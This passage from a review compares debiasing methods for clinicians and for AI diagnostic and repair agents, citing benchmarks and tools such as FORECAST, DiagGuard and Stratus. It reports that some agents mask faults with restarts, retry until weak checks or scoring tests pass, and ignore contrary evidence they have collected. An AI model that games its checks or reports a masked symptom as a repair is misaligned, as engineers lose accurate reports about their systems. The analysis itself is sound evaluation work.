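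Extra time alone doesn't explain it well. Hartigan and colleagues cite a trial in which residents told to slow down took longer but were no more accurate. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, 117 residents averaged 115 seconds on correct diagnoses and 129 seconds on wrong ones, probably because easy cases are quicker. That study also used Mamede's method to try to induce availability bias, but it failed, which is a reason for caution about the 2010 result.

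Reflection may also require knowledge. Hartigan and colleagues describe another experiment by Mamede in which deliberate thought helped residents on complex cases but made students less accurate. Another approach is to teach the missing knowledge directly. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, randomly assigned 91 residents in Brazil to compare diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. Residents who hadn't practised on the relevant diseases were later twice as likely to mistake a disease for one they had recently seen, and their accuracy was 40% lower. The effect is much larger than most reasoning tools achieve, but it applies only to the diseases the residents had compared.

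For models, the closest equivalent to slowing down is a higher reasoning-effort setting, which lets the model write more before it answers. Bi and colleagues tested this on GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, using 90 staged failures. The higher setting changed accuracy by a few percentage points at most and took up to seven times as long. Switching on reasoning also helped little in Srirag and colleagues' triage test.

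### Listing alternatives and using contrary evidence

In psychology experiments, asking people to consider other outcomes has reduced their overconfidence, but Hartigan and colleagues found little evidence on whether it improves diagnosis. In one study, it led medical students to list more possible diagnoses and justify them better, but this doesn't necessarily make the final diagnosis more accurate.

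Models can also list alternatives without investigating them. Riddell and colleagues required every answer to include three possible causes, but anchoring was still one of the failures most strongly associated with wrong answers. In one of their examples, a model's output lists three services whose connections it should check, but the model checks only one. A prompt that demands more alternatives would make such a trajectory look better without leading the model to check more services.

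Some newer designs therefore attach a test to each alternative. In *TopoEvo* (2026), one agent proposes causes and must state for each what evidence would support it, what would refute it and which data to query. Other agents collect the data, and a judge agent must explicitly rule out the strongest competing causes. In *Hypothesize-Then-Verify* (2026), a small statistical model lists candidate causes, so the list doesn't depend on which causes a language model generates first. Small language models then check each candidate separately.

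It can also matter when a model considers alternatives. *MeDxAgent* (2026), which questions simulated patients, can choose questions that distinguish between its leading diagnoses. Its developers turn this on only after a set number of questions, because early guesses are weak and could anchor everything that follows.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) provides the best evidence on how agents handle contrary evidence. Agents had to diagnose faults by running experiments on test subjects that the paper calls organisms. For 43 of these organisms, at least one experiment could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation. The agents ran 6,596 experiments before committing to a diagnosis, and 24.1% of them could distinguish the two, compared with 19.2% if the agents had chosen at random.

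The agents were barely better than chance at choosing informative experiments, but they usually found evidence that distinguished the explanations anyway. If each experiment has a 19.2% chance of being informative, the chance that at least one of ten is informative is 1 − 0.808¹⁰, or 88%. The agents ran a median of 16 more experiments after finding this evidence, then often failed to use it in their conclusion. Similarly, the SREGym agent kept mentioning a changed password but still blamed memory.

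If this is typical of troubleshooting agents, telling them to look for contrary evidence addresses the smaller problem. It may be more useful to make an agent review its results before it acts and list the ones its diagnosis can't explain. That list would have to include the password. The agent might still keep its diagnosis, but a tester could check that fairly easily.

### Checklists and fixed procedures

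Hartigan and colleagues report that a surgical safety checklist, which helps ensure that people complete steps they already know, reduced complications and deaths in hospital. Diagnostic checklists are meant to do something harder, and their results are mixed. A mnemonic checklist improved medical students' decisions in written cases, but a tool for spotting biases while reading heart tracings had no overall effect on errors. Neither did SLOW, which people also completed as a checklist.

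Fixed procedures can make an agent miss evidence. Bi and colleagues compared five published diagnostic agents that fix part of the investigation in advance with three simple set-ups that leave the investigation to the model: a single request with all the evidence attached, a model that can query a database, and Codex. Averaged over three inexpensive models, the simple set-ups identified the right component in 65 to 77% of the 90 cases, and the published agents did so in 16 to 53%.

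FoA, the best published agent, follows written operating procedures. If the procedure it selects has no step for reading logs, FoA doesn't read them. In one case, calls from an online shop's cart to its inventory service were failing, and the cart's log contained 609 "connection refused" messages that named the inventory service. GPT-6 Luna found the cause in a single request because the evidence included that log.

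The result isn't uniform, since FoA matched Codex at 71% on the 17 cases with the most kinds of data. Bi and colleagues also compared whole systems, so their results don't show how much FoA's procedures help or hurt it. SADE's playbooks had mixed effects in FaulT-Bench too. A short checklist to complete before finishing may avoid some of these problems, since it adds steps without restricting what the agent can read.

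### Second opinions and critics

Second opinions have had mixed results in studies of pathology samples and medical images. In one success that Hartigan and colleagues cite, extra independent readings of mammograms modestly increased the number of cancers found.

The value of a second opinion depends on how independent it is. Suppose that three reviewers are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is right in

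0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

or 78% of cases. If they always make the same errors, the figure stays at 70%. Three copies of one model reading the same logs are probably closer to the second case. And if each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three independent reviewers is right in just 35% of cases.

Many diagnostic agents now include a critic. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) describes the Challenger in Microsoft's medical system MAI-DxO, which looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. In *OpsAgent*, the agent used at Lenovo, specialist agents review one another's reasoning. Its developers say this improves accuracy. The reviews also leave a record that engineers can check.

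Comparisons between whole systems are less encouraging. In mABC, agents with different roles vote on the cause. Bi and colleagues found that mABC did worse than NSigma, a statistical method that uses no language model and got 39% of cases right. Lu and colleagues ran mABC and Claude Code on the same model, and mABC did much worse. *Hypothesize-Then-Verify* also argues that extra agents and repeated evaluations leave alternatives underexplored.

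These results count against elaborate teams of agents, but not necessarily against critics. mABC differs from Claude Code in much more than its voting, including how it reads the data. A fairer test of critics would compare Codex plus one critic with Codex alone, given the same extra time. A critic that can run its own checks may also be more useful than one that only rereads the first agent's account, since its checks could find something the first agent never saw.

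### Feedback on outcomes

Doctors often don't learn what happens to patients after sending them home, so they may repeat a mistake without knowing it. Hartigan and colleagues describe hospital doctors who used a guided reflection tool to review the cases of readmitted patients. The doctors changed how they planned discharges, and 30-day readmissions fell and stayed lower. This is one of the few results here that concern real patients instead of written cases, but it doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the reflection.

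Automated feedback lets people practise on far more cases. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* covers 12,400 virtual cases completed by 1,066 medical students, who misdiagnosed 20% of them. The students made an average of 1.0 cognitive errors per misdiagnosed case and 0.56 per correctly diagnosed case. This comparison helps show what feedback should address, but it isn't evidence that feedback reduced the errors.

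An agent can receive feedback through training or through notes from earlier incidents. *OpsAgent*, for example, uses its root-cause reports for later training. If a report contains a wrong diagnosis that nobody has corrected, the agent may learn to repeat it. The agent in Microsoft's high-memory example relied on a note that an earlier restart had worked. It might have looked for the cause if the note had included the fact that the problem had since returned.

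### What counts as success in an agent

The invented agent from earlier worked on 200 incidents, repaired 120, masked 30 and left 50 unresolved. If a prompt like Handler's made it more willing to admit that it doesn't know the cause, it might repair 118, mask 12 and leave 70 unresolved. Its masking rate would fall from 30/150 (20%) to 12/130 (9%), which would help the engineers who rely on its reports. But it would repair two fewer faults, so the prompt wouldn't have made it better at repair. If another prompt made the agent list five alternatives in every report and it still repaired 120 faults, that prompt would have changed only the reports.

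| Method | In clinicians | In models | Verified root-cause repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching or warning about bias | Better recognition of biases, but no fewer errors in Sherbino's trial | Large gains for some biases, lower accuracy for others | No evidence of a gain; a general warning could do harm |
| Cognitive forcing | No benefit from SLOW | In use, sometimes at high cost | Unproven; could add false alarms |
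| Instruction to abstain | Not tested in these trials | Fewer unfounded answers, usually at little cost | Could reduce false fixes, but adds no repairs unless the agent or a person then investigates further |
| Structured reflection | Small gains for residents | More reasoning effort adds little to diagnosis | Unproven |
| Alternatives and contrary evidence | Longer lists; effect on accuracy unclear | Agents find contrary evidence but often don't use it | Unproven; worth testing first |
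| Checklists | Good results in surgery, mixed in diagnosis | Fixed procedures can hide evidence | Unproven; a short final check is safer than a fixed procedure |
| Second opinions | Modest gains from independent readings | Voting agents did worse than simple ones | Unproven; depends on independence |
| Feedback on outcomes | Fewer readmissions in one study | Can teach restarts if success means a quiet alert | Unproven; needs feedback about the fault |

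To test one of these methods, a team can run the same agent on the same staged faults with and without the method, then replay each failure. A third set of runs should include an equally long instruction with no debiasing content, such as "review your work before you finish". Otherwise, the team can't tell whether the method helped or the agent benefited from a second look, which is the problem with the 2010 reflection experiment. All three sets need the same limits on time and cost, and some of the systems should have no fault.

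Suppose an agent repairs 15% of faults only with a debiasing method and 5% only without it, so the method raises the repair rate by ten percentage points. Detecting that improvement would take about 155 different faults, each run once with the method and once without. That is more faults than SREGym contains, but far fewer than the number of participants a clinical trial would need to detect the small effect that Staal and colleagues found.

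## Giving agents better evidence and independent checks

Prompts that ask a model to reflect have done little for diagnosis, possibly because they add no new information. A developer can instead supply information that the agent wouldn't have found by itself, or require it to pass a check before it finishes. Some of these methods have produced much larger gains than debiasing prompts. But most of the gains are in diagnosis, and few of the studies looked closely at whether the fault was gone.

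### An account of how the program failed

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* describes FORECAST, a program that compares failing runs of faulty code with passing ones. It needs a test that reproduces the failure, which it runs along with passing tests that use some of the same code. It records what happens inside the program during each run, such as which conditions hold and which functions call which. For each function that both kinds of run reach, it picks the observations that best separate failing runs from passing ones. It also notes calls that only failing runs make. FORECAST puts up to ten of these observations in the order they occurred to form a "cause chain", which it adds to the bug report before the agent starts. It builds the chain without using a language model.

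In the shop example, an order for "12" items works but an order for "1,200" crashes. The crash report lists only `unit_price`. A cause chain might show that `text.isdigit()` was false in `read_quantity`, and then that `quantity` was zero in `unit_price`. This gives an agent a reason to look at `read_quantity` before adding a guard at the crash site.

FORECAST scores each observation with a correlation. If *a* failing and *b* passing records have the feature, and *c* failing and *d* passing records lack it, the score is

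(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*))

Suppose a condition holds in both of two failing records and in two of ten passing ones. Its score is 16/√640 = 0.63, just above the usual cut-off of 0.6. A condition that separates failing from passing records perfectly scores 1. Both observations in the shop example would score 1, although one is close to the fault and the other is a consequence of it, so the score doesn't distinguish causes from symptoms. FORECAST also doesn't intervene on the program, so it hasn't shown that anything in the chain causes anything else in Woodward's sense.

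The researchers tested five repair agents on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs and requests from 12 Python projects. Each agent ran on two models, with and without the chain, for a total of 6,000 attempts. With the chain, the share of resolved issues rose from 48.5% to 70.9% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 31.2% to 56.1% on Qwen3.5, a smaller open model. All five agents improved on both models. The smallest gain was 8 percentage points and the largest was 45, for RepairAgent on Haiku.

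Any extra text might prompt an agent to work differently, so the researchers also gave two agents the cause chain of a different issue from the same project. They tried several other substitutes as well, all with Qwen3.5:

| Added to the bug report | Issues resolved by mini-SWE-agent | Issues resolved by RepairAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average of three runs) | 118 | 52 |
| Another issue's cause chain | 119 | 54 |
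| Only the locations in the right chain | 125 | 66 |
| The right observations in random order | 150 | 96 |
| Output of the failing tests | 150 | Not tested |
| The right cause chain (average of three runs) | 198 | 173 |
| The right cause chain and the test output | 234 | Not tested |

The wrong chain was about as long as the right one and looked just as plausible, yet it made almost no difference, so the gain must come from the chain's information about the particular failure. Most studies of debiasing prompts lack this kind of control. However, this control doesn't show what would happen with a chain about the right failure that pointed to the wrong cause, which would better test whether agents anchor on the evidence they receive.

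The order of the observations also mattered, since shuffling them left only about 40% of the gain. This makes sense if order is the main clue to which observation lies nearer the fault. Locations alone helped little, although Kumushi's ranking of suspect code, which came with the code itself, may have helped it reach root causes.

Only 12% of the chains named a line in the part of the code that the developer's fix changed, and 55% named a file that it changed. Agents gained almost as much from the 45% that named no changed file. The researchers think the chains help by showing which code the failing test uses and where its run diverges from the others.

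### Whether "resolved" means repaired

An issue counts as resolved if the patch makes the developer's failing tests pass and breaks none of the tests that already passed. The symptom fixes described earlier met this same standard. FORECAST also builds its chains from those tests, so the evidence and the score share a source. Three of the agents never see the tests, so the chain could simply be leaking information to them about what the tests cover.

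Leakage doesn't explain the whole gain. The output of the failing tests leaks the same information more directly, yet it produced only 40% of the gain. RepairAgent gained the most, even though it can run the tests with or without the chain. But it keeps trying until it passes the tests that decide its score, so its 89% on Haiku is weak evidence of how often it would repair a bug with no such tests.

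One of the researchers compared 50 resolved patches from each of two set-ups with the developers' own fixes. For mini-SWE-agent on Qwen3.5, 43 of the 50 patches behaved like the developer's fix, and for RepairAgent on Haiku, 45 did. The other 12 passed the tests but missed part of what the developers intended. Without the chain, mini-SWE-agent resolved 30 of its 50 issues, 25 of them correctly, and RepairAgent resolved 26 of its 50, 22 of them correctly.

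These samples allow a rough correction. For mini-SWE-agent, the number of correct patches would rise from about 101 (121 × 25/30) to 169 (196 × 43/50), a gain of 68 compared with 75 when judged by tests alone. The same calculation for RepairAgent gives a gain of about 129 instead of 135. Most of the improvement therefore seems real. However, the judge knew which version produced each patch, and the figures without the chain come only from issues that both versions resolved. Kumushi's raters labelled patches as root-cause or symptom fixes, but nobody did so here.

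FORECAST takes a median of 40 minutes of machine time per issue, and the slowest case took almost 11 hours. In return, the agents running on Haiku used fewer tokens, and the model cost per resolved issue fell from $0.85 to $0.49. FORECAST also needs a failing test, which is harder to provide in practice than the machine time. In SWE-bench Lite, the developers had already written one, but an agent with a new bug report would first have to write its own, and the models that Cai and colleagues tested often wrote invalid ones.

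### Checks before and after an investigation

DiagGuard adds evidence and checks to agents that diagnose running systems. Lu and colleagues designed it after their study of failed trajectories. It has two parts, the Grounder and the Verifier, and works in this order:

1. Before the investigation, the Verifier has the agent audit its approach for steps that agents often skip and measurements they often misread.
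2. Before the agent's first query, the Grounder gives it a profile of what there is to search, based on what the data actually contain. Otherwise the agent would see only how the tables are laid out.
3. The agent investigates as usual.
4. When the agent drafts a diagnosis, the Verifier makes it reconcile that diagnosis with the evidence it has collected.

In one incident, a disk fault on a storage node slowed the services that depended on it. Working alone, the agent blamed an advertising service that was always noisy and never checked the storage. With DiagGuard, it went on to check the infrastructure and found the faulty node.

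Lu and colleagues tested DiagGuard on two sets of incidents that they hadn't used to design it. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and incident set, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The smallest and largest gains both come from a set of only 57 incidents, where 3.5 points is two incidents. mABC gained the most, having found the cause in two of the 57 without DiagGuard. ThinkDepth.ai, a much better agent, gained 3.5 and 7.0 points on that set and 6.5 and 9.0 on the larger one.

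They measured the effect of each part on the larger set, with 400 incidents and five runs of ThinkDepth.ai on the model Doubao:

| Version | Correct diagnoses | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 43.5% | $0.09 |
| With the Verifier | 47.6% | $0.17 |
| With the Grounder | 48.0% | $0.10 |
| With both | 52.5% | $0.16 |

The Grounder added 4.5 points for about a cent, and the Verifier added 4.1 points for about eight cents. Extra effort alone doesn't explain these gains well, since the most expensive version gained the least. But Lu and colleagues didn't test a neutral instruction of the same length, so some of the Verifier's effect may come from simply having the agent look again.

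On the smaller set, agents under DiagGuard left a claimed link between two services untested in 45% of runs, down from 57%, and abandoned a source of evidence after an error in 5%, down from 15%. They misread measurements about as often as before (14% of runs, compared with 12%). The Verifier can make an agent look again, but it isn't an independent reviewer, and one would expect misreadings to persist if the same model both reads the evidence and checks the reading.

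The agent alone also found the right cause at least once in five runs for 62.3% of the incidents, well above its average of 43.5%, so it could often find the cause but didn't do so reliably. Running it five times would help only if someone could tell which answer was right. DiagGuard stops at the diagnosis, so its answers can't be checked by testing a repair.

### How much structure to add

Bi and colleagues found that simple set-ups outperformed five published diagnostic agents, which seems to favour less structure. They also measured the share of each agent's model calls that its program made regardless of what the model had decided. This share was 51% for FoA, 35% for RCAgent, 29% for RCA-Agent, at least 10% for mABC and zero for the simple set-ups.

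What an agent's fixed steps exclude probably matters more than how many it has. FoA was the most accurate published agent and mABC the least, a ranking that the number of fixed steps doesn't explain. mABC follows failing calls from one service to the next, so in the case of the refused inventory connections it never examined the inventory service, which had stopped receiving calls.

The comparison also put FoA at some disadvantage. In its original design, FoA chooses a written procedure based on the fault type named in the alert. Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would have revealed part of the answer. Without it, FoA with GPT-6 Luna fell back on a generic procedure in 69 of the 90 cases. FoA might do better for an operator whose alerts name the fault type. Bi and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that fixed steps cause the lower accuracy, and suggest testing this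 by removing the fixed steps from one agent.

*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found the same ranking on other incidents. Codex or Claude Code named the full cause in 36.1% of cases on average across four models, compared with 17.9% for RCA-Agent and 5.6% for mABC. The paper also introduces OpsHarness, which adds a different kind of structure. It gives a general agent notes about the system it is diagnosing, and updates them from past incidents whose true cause someone has confirmed. For example, a note might be that a certain error counter is always high under load.

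OpsHarness keeps a new note only if it improves accuracy or cost on the incidents it came from, without making the other measure materially worse, and does no harm on a separate sample of incidents. Accuracy rose to 41.4% with the basic system and to 59.0% with the learned notes.

Some of that gain may not carry over to real outages. OpsHarness learned from the first 80% of each set of incidents and was tested on the rest. Bi and colleagues point out that one of the two benchmarks injects faults into only five services per system, so an agent could learn which services to suspect. Testing on other incidents from the same benchmark wouldn't reveal this. Real companies have recurring faults too, but they wouldn't want an agent to check only the services that have failed before.

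These results are compatible because DiagGuard and OpsHarness add information and leave the agent free to investigate, whereas a fixed procedure can keep the agent from seeing the decisive log. A better model may help more than either. In Bi's comparison, moving from GPT-6 Luna to GPT-6.1 Sol raised the accuracy of the two simple agents by 14 to 18 points and made them more consistent. Over three runs, Codex's accuracy ranged from 62 to 76% with Luna and from 87 to 88% with Sol.

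### Undoing changes that make things worse

An agent that acts on a live system can do damage if its diagnosis is wrong. Chen and colleagues limit that damage in Stratus by treating each attempted repair as a transaction, a group of changes that the agent keeps or reverses together. Stratus records the system's state, runs up to 20 commands, and compares the severity score μ before and after. If severity has risen or the system has crashed, Stratus restores the recorded state and can try something else.

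Suppose severity starts at 15. If an attempted upgrade raises it to 22 partway through but leaves it at 11, Stratus keeps the change. If the upgrade instead installs a bad version and leaves severity at 30, Stratus reverses it and severity returns to 15. Each attempt therefore ends at or below the level where it began, so no series of attempts can end above 15.

The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, each attempt has a limited length, and undoing a change restores the earlier state exactly. Stratus blocks or replaces commands it can't reverse, for instance by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when a change affects an application's own data or an outside system. *DART* (2026) argues that, for agents in general, saving earlier states isn't enough for a sound recovery if later work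 depends on the step being undone.

The guarantee also covers only the state between attempts, so users still experience the period at 30. The proof assumes that the system doesn't change while the agent is only reading, but a leaking service keeps filling its memory during the investigation. The rule therefore stops the agent's own changes from leaving the system worse, as measured by μ, but the fault can still make it worse.

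The rule doesn't require a repair, so it accepts a restart that hides a leak, and even a change that has no effect. It can also reverse a valid correction. If an earlier agent deleted the alert for failed requests, restoring that alert makes it fire. This raises the alert count and therefore the severity, so the rule can undo the restoration.

Agents clear more failures when they can undo their changes and try again. On AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems, Stratus with GPT-4o cleared nine, but only two when limited to one attempt. The full version cost an average of $0.88 per problem, or $1.27 per cleared failure. The one-attempt version cost $0.16 per problem, or $1.06 per cleared failure. Retrying without undo cost about $4 per cleared failure, because most attempts started from the mess left by the previous one.

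More attempts also give an agent more chances to pass a weak check. Suppose an agent never finds the fault, but each attempt has a 10% chance of suppressing the symptoms long enough to pass. With ten attempts, the number Stratus allows, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Chen and colleagues inspected the nine AIOpsLab successes and judged that Stratus had dealt with the root cause or the triggering conditions in each, whereas on ITBench it mostly relied on restarts.

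A stricter version could provisionally keep a change when severity falls, then replay the original failure on a copy of the system. Until the copy withstood the replay, the agent would have to report that service was back but the fault might remain.

### What a better diagnosis is worth

The studies count different things, so their gains aren't directly comparable:

| Change | What counts as success | Without | With | Cost |
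|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORECAST, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Patch passes the tests | 48.5% | 70.9% | Lower model cost per resolved issue; 40 minutes of machine time |
| DiagGuard, Doubao | Correct root cause | 43.5% | 52.5% | $0.07 more per incident |
| Codex in place of FoA, GPT-6 Luna | Correct component | 54.4% | 68.9% | Under $0.01 per incident for Codex |
| OpsHarness, average of four models | Correct component, with fault type and time where required | 36.1% | 59.0% | Needs past incidents with confirmed causes |
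| Undo and retry, GPT-4o | Alerts, requests and components look healthy | 15.4% | 69.2% | $0.71 more per problem |

Only the FORECAST study compared repairs with known good ones, and it did so only for a sample. DiagGuard, OpsHarness and the simple agents didn't repair anything in these tests.

SREGym gives a rough idea of how much better diagnosis might improve repair. Without noise, Claude Code cleared 84% of the failures it had diagnosed correctly and 54% of the others, a gap of 29 points before rounding. If correct diagnosis caused that whole gap, raising diagnostic accuracy by nine points, as DiagGuard did, would clear about 0.09 × 29 = 2.6 more failures per hundred. For Codex, whose gap was 41 points, the figure would be 3.7. Both estimates are probably too high, because failures that are easy to diagnose are often easy to repair as well.
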